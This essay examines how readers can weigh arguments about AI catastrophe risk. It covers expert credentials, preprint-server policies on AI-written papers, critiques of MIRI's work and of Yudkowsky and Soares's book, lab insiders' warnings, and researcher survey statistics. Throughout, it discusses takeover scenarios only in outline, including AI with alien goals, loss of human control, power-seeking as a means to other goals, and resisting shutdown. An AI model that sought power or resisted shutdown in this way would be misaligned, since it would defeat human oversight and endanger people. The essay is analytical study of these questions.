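Someone does occasionally record the failures. Gerhard Woeginger, a computer scientist, kept a public list of claimed solutions to P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. By 2016 the list had 116 entries, and none had settled the question. Many claimed the answer was yes and many claimed it was no, so many had to be wrong whichever was true. The list shows how many failures a single famous problem can produce, but it doesn't give a general success rate for outsiders, because not all the claimants were outsiders and P versus NP is unusually hard.

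Nobody has a comparable list for AI risk, so readers judging an unknown author's argument can't start from a measured success rate for outsiders. They have to look for other evidence about the author and the argument.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree about something the layperson can't judge directly. He described five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree with them, what qualified people think of their competence (including their degrees and posts), their interests and biases, and their track records.

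A listener who can't follow a technical argument can still notice whether the experts answer each other's objections. If one keeps answering them and the other ignores them, the first probably knows the subject better. But Goldman warned that skilled debaters can look well informed merely because they are quick and polished.

Counting supporters is also harder than it looks. If one expert already believes a claim, a second expert's agreement matters only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. It multiplies the odds of the claim by this ratio:

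P(second agrees | first believes it and it is true) / P(second agrees | first believes it and it is false)

If a second expert would agree with the first 80% of the time when a claim is true and 40% of the time when it is false, the ratio is 2. The second expert's agreement then doubles the odds that the claim is true. A disciple who repeats whatever a guru believes is just as likely to agree when the claim is false, so the ratio is 1, and even a thousand such disciples add no evidence. The same is true of AI researchers who adopt their colleagues' view of the risk, whichever view that is.

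Goldman thought track records might be a layperson's best evidence. Someone who knows no astronomy can't follow the calculation behind a predicted eclipse, but can go outside on the day and look. After several correct predictions, they can reasonably trust the astronomer about things that are harder to check.

### Experts in the wrong field

Credentials are most misleading when an expert speaks about another subject. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) calls it epistemic trespassing when someone competent in one field passes judgement in another where they lack the necessary evidence or skills. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who promoted large doses of vitamin C as a medical treatment.

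Trespassers may reply that the other field has no evidence that would change their minds, or that their existing skills are enough. Ballantyne accepts that this is sometimes true, but thinks they are often in a poor position to know, because people who lack a skill usually can't notice the mistakes that result. He recommends that they become less confident or work with people from the other field. Self-taught writers are not quite trespassers in this sense, because they have no recognised expertise in another field, but they can lack the same evidence and skills.

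The risk from AI depends on politics as well as engineering, so everyone who gives an overall probability has to make some judgements outside their own expertise. Pointing out that someone has done this can't settle which side is right. It is more useful when assessing a particular step in an argument, such as a philosopher's claim about what training does to a neural network.

### Judging someone with no track record

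Nobody has a track record of forecasting AI as far ahead as 2100, and degrees are evidence of other skills. Financial interests are visible, but they could bias forecasts in either direction, since a company may profit if people think its products are safe, and a safety organisation may get more donations if people think AI is dangerous. Readers still have some useful ways to test these forecasts.

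One way to judge an author's work is to check a few details, such as a calculation, a quotation or the description of an experiment. An author who gets several of these wrong has probably been careless elsewhere. Another is to ask whether opponents recognise their own views in the author's account of them. Wolfgang Schwarz complained that the paper on functional decision theory misrepresents rival theories, and specialists in those theories could check whether he is right.

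How an author responds to a proven mistake is also informative. The *AI 2027* forecasters withdrew an argument and paid the critic who had refuted it. That is a reason to trust their next correction, but not the dates they forecast. Finally, an author can start a track record by predicting what will happen in the next year or two. Someone who expects AI systems to resist shutdown within decades should be able to say what experiments will find much sooner, although success at such predictions is only weak evidence about long-range ones.

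These tests are much better at exposing unreliable authors than at showing that a conclusion is true. A careful, honest person who describes every opponent fairly can still be wrong about superhuman AI. The tests also take time, so a reader with hundreds of manuscripts can't apply them to each one.

### When anyone can produce a convincing paper

Until recently, readers could often dismiss bad work by outsiders at a glance. Writing thirty pages in a field's vocabulary, with suitable references and replies to the usual objections, took months of study, and it was obvious when someone had not done it. Now a chatbot can produce such a paper for someone who cannot tell whether it is right. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* addresses people who sincerely believe they have made a discovery with a chatbot's help, and warns that many more of them have been fooled than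 have discovered anything.

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) compared the writing and quality of papers in three preprint repositories. Among papers written without AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to appear later in a peer-reviewed venue. Among AI-assisted papers, the relationship was reversed. The paper suggests that reviewers who can no longer rely on good writing as a sign of quality may pay more attention to authors' reputations and employers. That would be unfortunate for outsiders, since AI can help people with good ideas who write badly or in a second language.

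In *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, Ruby (2026) ran samples of LessWrong posts through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text that the site uses. Pangram flagged 16% of submissions from new users in 2024 and 74% in 2026. For established users, the share rose from 3% to 6%. Each figure rests on only 80 posts, but the rise among new users is far too large to be chance.

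Ruby hoped to win a bounty by finding a passage the detector got wrong, and also wanted to be fair to new users who denied using AI. The detector flagged none of 1,226 passages written before 2020, although Ruby had picked ones that seemed likely to cause false alarms. If the passages were independent, the false alarm rate on such text is probably below 0.25%. But the rate could be higher for new users today, because people who learned to write partly by reading chatbots may sound more like them than earlier writers did.

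LessWrong first let established users submit AI-assisted text if they had put in enough work. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* suggested at least a minute for every 50 words. *New LessWrong editor also an update to our LLM policy* sets out the current rules, which require them to put AI-written passages in labelled blocks. The site automatically rejects posts with too much unlabelled AI text. The policy is close to a complete ban for first-time users. Authors who don't write English fluently can write in their own language and have an AI translate it word for word.

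The moderators' main reason applies well to AI risk. A reader who asks why an author is so confident of a claim should not discover that a chatbot wrote the sentence and the author doesn't really believe it. A stated probability of catastrophe is worth little if nobody believes it. But the detector only indicates whether a person or a chatbot wrote the text, not whether the argument is good, so a bad essay written entirely by hand will pass.

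### arXiv's new limits

arXiv has made it harder for newcomers to post anything at all. An email address from a university or research institute used to be enough for a first submission. Since 21 January 2026, according to Jones (2026), first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, told Jones that the rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish. Mathematicians can avoid it if they have an institutional address and are already a co-author of a paper on arXiv.

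Endorsers do not have to check whether a paper is correct, so an author mainly needs to find someone willing to vouch for them. arXiv's *Math Endorsement* page recommends asking someone the author knows personally, such as a thesis supervisor, and discourages emailing many strangers. Finding such a person is much harder for someone self-taught than for a doctoral student. Some established authors refuse all endorsement requests. Monperrus considers them, but asks for the full draft and runs it through an AI review. In an *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher describes disclosing a disability, asking for an accommodation and being told that arXiv could not make exceptions.

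On 1 October 2026 arXiv also limited each submitter to two papers a month, with no more than three under consideration at once. Boboris reports that September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small group of authors was sending in many poor papers and delaying good ones by days or weeks. Authors who leave unchecked AI output in a paper, such as references to nonexistent work, also risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026).

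Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the amount of published science to the time volunteers have, and that rejected papers count towards it. Avasthi had a chatbot organise these complaints into an essay, then argued with the chatbot and revised the draft, an example of AI-assisted text expressing a real person's considered view. The cosmology blogger telescoper (2026) notes that the limit applies to whoever submits a paper, so large teams can take turns. A researcher working alone can't, but few careful researchers finish more than two papers a month. The endorsement rule is a much greater obstacle for unknown authors than the cap, which may even help them by shortening the queue.

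Essays about future AI face barriers besides arXiv's rule on position papers. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, stopped taking most papers about AI, including theories about its future, for about three months from November 2025. SocArXiv's director, Cohen (2026), explains that the pause was meant to relieve moderators, encourage authors to submit elsewhere and allow time to write a policy.

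### Good work by unknown authors

Suppose unknown authors send a moderator 100 papers, of which 20 are sound, and the moderator has time to read 50. If the moderator picks at random, about 10 of those 50 will be sound. Now suppose AI triples the number of unsound papers, from 80 to 240. The moderator can still read only 50, now out of 260, and about 4 of them will be sound. A sound paper's chance of being read has fallen from 50% to 19%.

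An endorsement rule can improve on this. If half of the sound papers get endorsed, but only 5% of the unsound ones, the moderator receives 10 sound papers and 12 unsound ones and can read them all. That is as many good papers as before AI. But the other 10 sound papers now have no chance, and they come from people without contacts in the field. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. arXiv could estimate them by having specialists read a random sample of the papers that don't get endorsed.

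Outsiders would get a fairer hearing if reviewers had an easy way to check the work itself, rather than asking who the author knows. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, sent the *Annals of Mathematics* a proof about the gaps between prime numbers. The journal accepted it in about five weeks because specialists could follow the argument and see that it worked. Unknown researchers who submit theorems or experiments about AI can offer similar checks. An essay on what superhuman AI would want can't be checked in a comparable way, so its author depends most on the contacts and reputation that outsiders lack.

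## How have outsiders in the AI risk debate been judged?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI have faced more scrutiny than any other outsiders in the AI risk debate. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer introduced Yudkowsky as someone who never attended college and whose essays show "the arrogance of the autodidact", and called that arrogance part of his charm. Such remarks about his education and manner give a reader little reason to accept or reject what he wrote about AI.

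Holden Karnofsky examined the arguments much more closely. He co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities that do the most good per dollar, and later led Open Philanthropy. Writing for GiveWell (2010), he regretted that many people laughed off the risks of AI, but he did not think MIRI was a strong choice for donors.

### Karnofsky's objections in 2012

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained at length why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, since renamed MIRI. He posted the critique on LessWrong, where many of the institute's supporters would read it. According to the Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky* page, it became the site's most upvoted article.

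The institute expected that someone would eventually build an AI far more intelligent than people, that this AI would single-mindedly pursue a goal, and that almost any goal would be fatal for humanity. It therefore wanted to develop a theory of safe, or "Friendly", goals first.

Karnofsky thought that switching on an AI built under this plan would carry a more than 90% chance of catastrophe, even if the institute believed it had found a safe goal and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the reasoning. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes. A proof of safety might contain an error or rely on a faulty definition of safety, as has often happened with security proofs in cryptography.

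Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would work out the best action and then carry it out. Almost all software was a tool, and he saw no reason why a superhuman program couldn't be one too. The institute had published almost nothing on why future AI would have to be an agent.

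His last main objection was that the institute's scenario depended on many specific developments, such as a sudden jump from specialised programs to general superhuman intelligence. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

Karnofsky's other complaints were about the institute itself. As far as he could find, its best-known supporters, the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, had not publicly agreed with its specific claims. Its staff seemed to consider themselves unusually rational, but had not tested this by achieving anything that others would recognise as impressive. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

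The theft was a reason not to give the institute money, but it had nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous. The objection about tools and agents would have been just as strong if a famous professor had run the institute. The lack of endorsements is harder to classify because it is indirect evidence about the arguments; competent people might have examined them and found a flaw. Karnofsky did not require degrees as proof of ability, and suggested that commercial success, a prestigious award or a clear innovation would also count.

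Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or not clearly answered in the institute's writing. Karnofsky counted this in the institute's favour.

### Why the experts were silent

Karnofsky later wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that he had once seen the lack of endorsements as the most important fact about MIRI. He had felt unqualified to judge its arguments, and he assumed that the relevant experts had strong objections they weren't bothering to publish. He guessed that these objections were about tools and agents.

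Karnofsky was able to test this guess after moving to San Francisco in 2013, where he met more people who worked on AI. He got the impression that most of their colleagues had no definite reasons to dismiss AI risk, but were uninterested in it or avoided it for fear of seeming unserious. In 2014 Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which Karnofsky thought made much the same case as MIRI, but more clearly and carefully. He had expected AI researchers to ignore the book or pan it, but Stuart Russell agreed that giving AI the right values was a real problem, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing. None of the AI researchers he read raised the distinction between tools and agents. Reports from the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico then persuaded him that AI researchers had no strong unstated objections.

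Progress in AI had also weakened the objection. Karnofsky came to think that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, might make agents easier to build than tools. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he concluded that no existing field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risk.

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Vincent Conitzer (2026) explains why academics were cautious. AI had been through several "winters", periods when its researchers had a bad reputation because they had promised far more than they could deliver. The field responded by valuing rigorous results over predictions. Conitzer attended a 2017 event in Asilomar, California, as an academic, and the first person to join him at a table began by asking when the intelligence explosion would happen. The term refers to a supposed runaway process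 in which AI systems design ever better AI systems. Conitzer recalls that the futurists there had to rely on very abstract reasoning, and that the academics disliked such speculation.

David Krueger said that most academics dismissed the AI safety community as "very fringe" until quite recently, which fits this account. MIRI may have made matters worse. Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI.

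If experts avoid a subject to protect their reputations, their silence about an argument is much weaker evidence against it than Karnofsky first assumed. Suppose experts would publicly endorse a good argument 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time. Silence is then nine times as likely if the argument is bad. Now suppose that endorsing either kind is embarrassing, so experts would endorse a good argument only 20% of the time and a bad one 5% of the time. Silence is then only about 1.2 times as likely if the argument is bad (95% versus 80%).

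Experts had no objections ready, but that doesn't show MIRI was right, because people who have hardly thought about an argument are unlikely to have found its flaws. Karnofsky had also come to think better of effective altruists over the same years, which he said made him readier to trust their arguments. He wasn't certain he had been right to change his mind.

### The review of MIRI's papers

Karnofsky had changed his mind about the problem, but he and his colleagues were still unconvinced by MIRI's attempts to solve it. For its 2016 review, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, with some preference for work by newer staff. Four dealt with how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. Two technical advisers read each of the four results that MIRI had written up. The advisers included Dario Amodei and Chris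 Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student, and one of its staff spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research might make AI safer.

Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The main exception was a paper that its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The five results were only a selection, so the comparison doesn't cover everything MIRI did in that time.

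The advisers' doubts about relevance were more serious. They generally did not think solving these problems would be crucial for reducing the risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, frontier labs still rely on deep learning, so this criticism looks stronger now.

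MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If good and bad work were equally likely to get an unfavourable verdict, the verdict is no evidence about the work's quality. But anyone with a poor review can use this defence, and someone who always accepts it can never learn from a review that their work is weak. MIRI got some support from Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest and tended to be most optimistic about its work. He may have understood the work better than the other advisers did, although people who spend years on a subject also tend to think it valuable.

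Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, after considering a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. It was unsure of its assessment and thought that a few unusually pessimistic researchers would be useful to the field. It also wanted to recognise that MIRI had been writing in depth about how to give AI the right values since 2001, when very few others were.

A year later, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, mainly because a leading machine-learning researcher had very positively reviewed MIRI's work on logical induction. This was the one result that no outside academic had reviewed in 2016, because MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked for confidentiality. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical on balance after hearing from its advisers, but it now saw a more robust case that the research might turn out to be extremely valuable. That can be enough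 to justify a grant, but one enthusiastic review should carry less weight in judging whether the research is sound, since reviewers often disagree about the same paper.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

MIRI's leaders later lost hope that anyone would solve the problem in time. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes a 2022 post in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve alignment, "or even try very hard". In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers can't choose what the AI systems they train will want, so a superhuman AI would have strange goals that leave no place for people, and that people would lose any conflict with it. They want governments to stop companies everywhere from developing such an AI.

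Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that humanity will get only one real attempt to make a superhuman AI safe, because nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone. They now use this argument against everyone else's plans. Karnofsky made a very similar objection to MIRI's own plan in 2012, arguing that a plan for Friendly AI would fail without trial and error.

Karnofsky's complaint about endorsements no longer applied. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies* lists recommendations from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the geneticist George Church, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Ben Bernanke, a Nobel laureate in economics. But the quotations were chosen to promote the book, and some did not endorse its conclusion. Bengio wrote only that exploring the possibilities it describes helps to bring out critical risks. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led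 the Pentagon's AI centre, thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration but doubted that AI was on course to cause human extinction.

Other readers were less impressed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought the situation worrying, but not nearly as worrying as the book suggests. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* should be full of evidence and isn't. They run an AI company and so have a commercial interest in the question, but readers can check this complaint for themselves. According to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, called the first two parts of the book the best explanation of the basic risk for a general audience. But he thought the book left out important counterarguments about how the world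 might change before anyone builds a superhuman AI.

The strongest criticism of the book's certainty came from Clara Collier, who also worries about superintelligent AI. In *More Was Possible*, she points out that humanity gets only one attempt if present systems are so different from superhuman ones that studying them can't teach us enough. That would make sense if AI went very suddenly from below human ability to far above it, but the book gives this idea two sentences in the introduction and never defends it. If progress is gradual, researchers can make mistakes on weaker systems and learn from them.

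Collier also objects that Yudkowsky's conclusion has stayed the same while the technology has changed completely. In 2006 he expected programmers to write AI by hand and argued that its values would change disastrously as it improved itself. The book argues that an AI's values will go wrong because developers grow it through training instead of writing it by hand. If AI's values would go wrong either way, the fact that today's systems are grown adds little to the case. Training might even help, since these systems learn from human writing. Collier concludes that the book's thesis is "selectively permeable to evidence".

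Responding to an earlier version of the review, Yudkowsky said that the arguments do not depend on fast progress. He is right about part of the case. If AI gradually became much more capable than people and had goals that conflict with ours, we could still lose control of it. But Yudkowsky and Soares are almost certain of disaster. To justify that certainty, they need a reason why many years of work on weaker systems would not be enough to prevent it.

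Rob Bensinger of MIRI defended the book in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He wrote that MIRI considers current safety work insufficient rather than irrelevant. In the comments, the philosopher William MacAskill asked how anyone could be so sure that it would be insufficient, even with help from advanced AI and extra time. MacAskill put the risk at 1–10%, depending on the definition, and thought 1–40% was a reasonable general range. Bensinger later conceded that he had been overconfident in interpreting MacAskill's views. He also thought the exact probability mattered much less than agreement that AI companies are irresponsible and that governments may need to slow them down.

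Other defenders of the book replied that its thesis is about what would happen, not how confident readers should be. That distinction is fair, but without a "probably" in the title, readers will naturally take the claim as near-certain. Mowshowitz would add "probably", and reports that Yudkowsky and Soares put humanity's chance of survival at about 0.5–2% if someone builds such an AI.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks the book's argument into four claims that must all be true, including that current methods can produce a superintelligence, that it would not share our interest in survival, and that the first fatal failure would be final. A reader who gives each claim a 90% probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument 0.9⁴, or about 66%. To reach 98%, the reader has to give each claim about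 99.5%. Soares objected to long chains of premises when he reviewed Carlsmith's report, but the calculation shows how little doubt the book allows about each claim.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested three reasons for such doubt. Happiness may be common among possible minds, training may tell us something about what an AI will later want, and people may be able to influence AI's behaviour long after the start. Mowshowitz replied that the book never claims that training tells us nothing, and that people's influence over AI would decline quickly once the AI became sufficiently superhuman. He called 98% an extreme level of confidence, but much less absurd than 2%.

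Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. This is a reason to distrust Yudkowsky's confidence, but Shariatmadari adds that someone can be overconfident and repeatedly predict doom, and still be right.

### Warnings from inside the labs

By the time the book came out, several leading AI researchers had voiced similar fears for years. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun, left Google in 2023 and began warning publicly about AI. That year, he and Bengio both signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Bengio put the probability of a catastrophic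 outcome at 20%, and Amodei, by then head of Anthropic, put the probability of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier labs, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of a real risk that AI progress could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They argued that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone, so they asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. They did not ask for an immediate halt, mention extinction or give a probability. Some went further in personal comments, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

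On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Klainerman (2026) reports in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that Coxon's posts had more than 170 million views within days, that researchers at Anthropic backed the warning, and that Amodei called for slower development of frontier models. One of those researchers, Evan Hubinger, put the risk at more than 10% within a decade.

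These estimates use different definitions and time frames, but all are far below the roughly 98% that Yudkowsky and Soares give. The estimates support the outsiders' general conclusion that AI could cause a catastrophe and deserves serious attention, but not the claim that catastrophe is almost certain.

The outsiders' arguments have a mixed record. Companies are now trying to build AI that designs better AI, an idea that made academics uncomfortable in 2017, and Conitzer names one such company, Recursive. MIRI was also closer to right than Karnofsky about agents, since labs now build both AI that only answers questions and AI that acts. But Yudkowsky was sceptical of neural networks for years, which he has admitted was a mistake, and the advisers' doubts about MIRI's research have held up well. *Pacing the Frontier* also gives rapid progress and competition as its reasons, and neither requires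 the claim that nearly any goal would make an AI kill everyone.

Even people who worry about AI risk may have different outcomes in mind. At an AI safety event in October 2026, Conitzer joined a group that tried to list the conditions under which it would be acceptable to let AI improve itself. The suggestions ranged from fixing computer security flaws to making sure the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thought the list varied so much because the participants were imagining very different scenarios.

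### How much the insiders' agreement adds

Some insiders learned about the risk from the outsiders whose views they now seem to confirm. Collier thinks most people in AI safety probably chose the field because of Yudkowsky in some way. If someone read his essays, became convinced and then joined a lab, their later agreement with him is not independent confirmation. What they have seen at the lab may be new evidence, but outsiders often can't examine it. Agreement from Hinton and Bengio counts for more as confirmation, because both had long careers in AI before they raised the alarm.

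Critics often suspect that warnings from AI companies are advertising, since an AI that could end the world must be very powerful. Conitzer considers some suspicion healthy, particularly when companies may soon sell shares to the public, but doubts that a company would promote a product by stressing the damage it could do. Many of the employees who give warnings seem sincere to Conitzer. Anthropic's staff have also played down the effects of self-improving AI, writing that slow processes such as drug trials and elections would still limit how fast most people's lives change.

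Lab employees also have reasons to understate the danger. Their income depends on continuing to build AI, and people who think the work is likely to kill everyone may resign or never apply. On the other hand, employees who aren't worried had little reason to sign *Pacing the Frontier*, and the published figures don't show how many people declined. Coxon gave up a job at a leading AI company, which suggests sincerity but is much weaker evidence that the warning is correct, because people can make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

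### Sceptics with credentials

LeCun, who thinks the risk is effectively zero, has long argued that language models lack the understanding of the physical world needed for human-level intelligence, and that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. The first argument falls within his expertise, but if it is right, it rules out only language models as a route to dangerous AI, and he is working on other routes. The second misses part of the case for concern, instrumental convergence, in which an AI could seek power as a means to other goals without any desire to dominate.

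LeCun's Turing Award doesn't settle the matter either, because the two people who shared it with him are both alarmed about AI risk. He also has a financial interest, since he worked for Meta for many years before starting his own AI company. A reader who discounts Anthropic's warnings because of its interests should discount LeCun's reassurance to the same degree, though his interest is no reason to dismiss his arguments.

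His confidence needs as much justification as Yudkowsky's. If "effectively zero" means one chance in 10,000, a reader could reach it by giving each of the four claims in the book's argument a 10% chance of being true, again assuming the earlier ones are true. Those probabilities are less extreme than the 99.5% per claim needed to reach 98%, but the reader still has to explain why each claim is so unlikely. A reader who thinks two of the claims are probably true has to be extremely doubtful about the other two to reach the same figure.

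The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* that people in some AI safety circles came to treat superintelligence as an article of faith. He traces this to online groups that thought it worth spending a lot to prevent even a very unlikely catastrophe. Karnofsky heard that argument from many of MIRI's supporters in 2012, but noted that MIRI's most prominent members rejected it. Yudkowsky and Soares now consider catastrophe almost certain. Newport's account of how the belief spread also doesn't show whether the belief is true.

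Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician known for work on black holes, addresses the arguments more directly. He accepts that AI systems can already improve parts of their own software, but sees this as very different from a process that keeps improving itself without human help. He compares this to biology, where chemists have made many components of living cells but, after seventy years of trying, have not assembled them into life that can reproduce and evolve. He also argues that AI systems pursue objectives that people give them, whereas major advances such as calculus or quantum mechanics required new concepts that nobody could have specified as an objective beforehand.

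Klainerman's expertise is most useful for judging what AI has achieved in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Klainerman is impressed by results like this, but argues that proving theorems is only part of mathematics. Niels Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree, but Évariste Galois explained why, with a theory that transformed algebra. Other leading mathematicians disagree about whether AI will make advances like Galois's. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, expects AI to become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and to propose good conjectures and definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman calls that prediction irresponsible, and readers can't tell which of them is right from their mathematical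 credentials.

Klainerman is outside his own field when he writes about origins-of-life chemistry and the future of AI, so he deserves the same caution there as a self-taught writer. The comparison with living cells shows that making components doesn't guarantee a working whole, but AI engineers already have working systems that they can run, test and improve. A more serious gap is that Klainerman expects machines to increasingly outperform people at tasks traditionally seen as measures of intelligence, even if humans continue to supply the important new designs. A very capable AI with harmful goals could be dangerous whoever designed it, so doubts about self-improvement are mainly a reason to expect slower progress, which would give people more time to find and correct mistakes.

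## How far do AI researchers disagree about the risk?

LeCun's "effectively zero" and Yudkowsky's near-certainty are the two ends of the debate, but they don't show how many researchers hold views close to either. Several teams have surveyed AI researchers to find out. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because the teams asked different people different questions.

### The AI Impacts surveys

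The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which put nearly the same questions to AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. It passed peer review and appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the survey's methods, Katja Grace mentions a fourth round in 2024, with results "coming soon".

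For the 2023 round, the team looked up everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading venues, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. In October 2023 it emailed about 18,500 working addresses and offered $50 for completing the survey. It received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

Each respondent got one of three questions about catastrophe, chosen at random. The first group gave a probability for "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The second group considered the same outcome, but only as a result of people's inability to control advanced AI. The third group answered the first question with a limit of 100 years. Everyone also answered a more general question. They had to assume that people eventually build machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% probability among five long-run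 outcomes for humanity. The worst was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example.

The table combines figures from the published paper with some from its preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024).

| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| People's inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
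| AI causes it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming machines surpass people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Few respondents were sure of either extreme. On the general question, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave an extremely good one at least a 5% chance. Many researchers who would take opposite sides in a public debate therefore consider the same outcomes possible but disagree about how likely each is.

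The median probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT came out and researchers' combined forecast for machines that surpass people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, yet the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Either researchers don't think the danger depends much on how soon such machines arrive, or they had not connected the two questions. The 2023 answers are now three years old, but this history is a reason not to assume that faster progress since then has made researchers more worried.

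### Why the mean is three times the median

On the first question, the mean was more than three times the median. Ten invented answers show how this can happen: 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 70%. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, is 5%. The mean is 164 / 10 = 16.4%. The middle half of the answers runs from 1% to 20%, a range of 19 percentage points. Grace, Stewart and colleagues report the same range for the real survey.

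The two most worried people contribute 120 of the 164 points. If the most worried person answered 100% instead of 70%, the mean would rise to 19.4% and the median would stay at 5%. The mean is high because a minority gave very high answers, and nobody can offset them by answering below 0%.

A headline that "AI researchers put the risk at 16%" would be misleading, since more than half gave less than 10%. But the median alone doesn't show that a substantial minority gave several times the median. The median is better for describing a typical researcher, and the mean is better for combining all the answers into a single probability with equal weight for each researcher.

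### Small changes in wording

A catastrophe from losing control of AI can't be more likely than a catastrophe from AI in general, because it is one kind of AI catastrophe. Yet the group that considered only loss of control gave a median probability of 10%, twice the 5% given by the group that considered AI catastrophes in general.

The two groups' answers differed less than the doubling of the median suggests. People usually answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them answer 10% or more. In the first group 47% did so, and in the second 51%. However, the second group's mean was also about three percentage points higher, a gap that would seldom arise by chance in groups of this size. Naming a specific cause may have made a catastrophe easier to imagine.

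The general question produced a discrepancy in the other direction. It asked respondents to assume that people build extremely capable machines, and it counted any extremely bad outcome. Both should have raised the answers, but the mean was only 9%, perhaps because respondents who have to divide 100% among five outcomes tend to give something to each.

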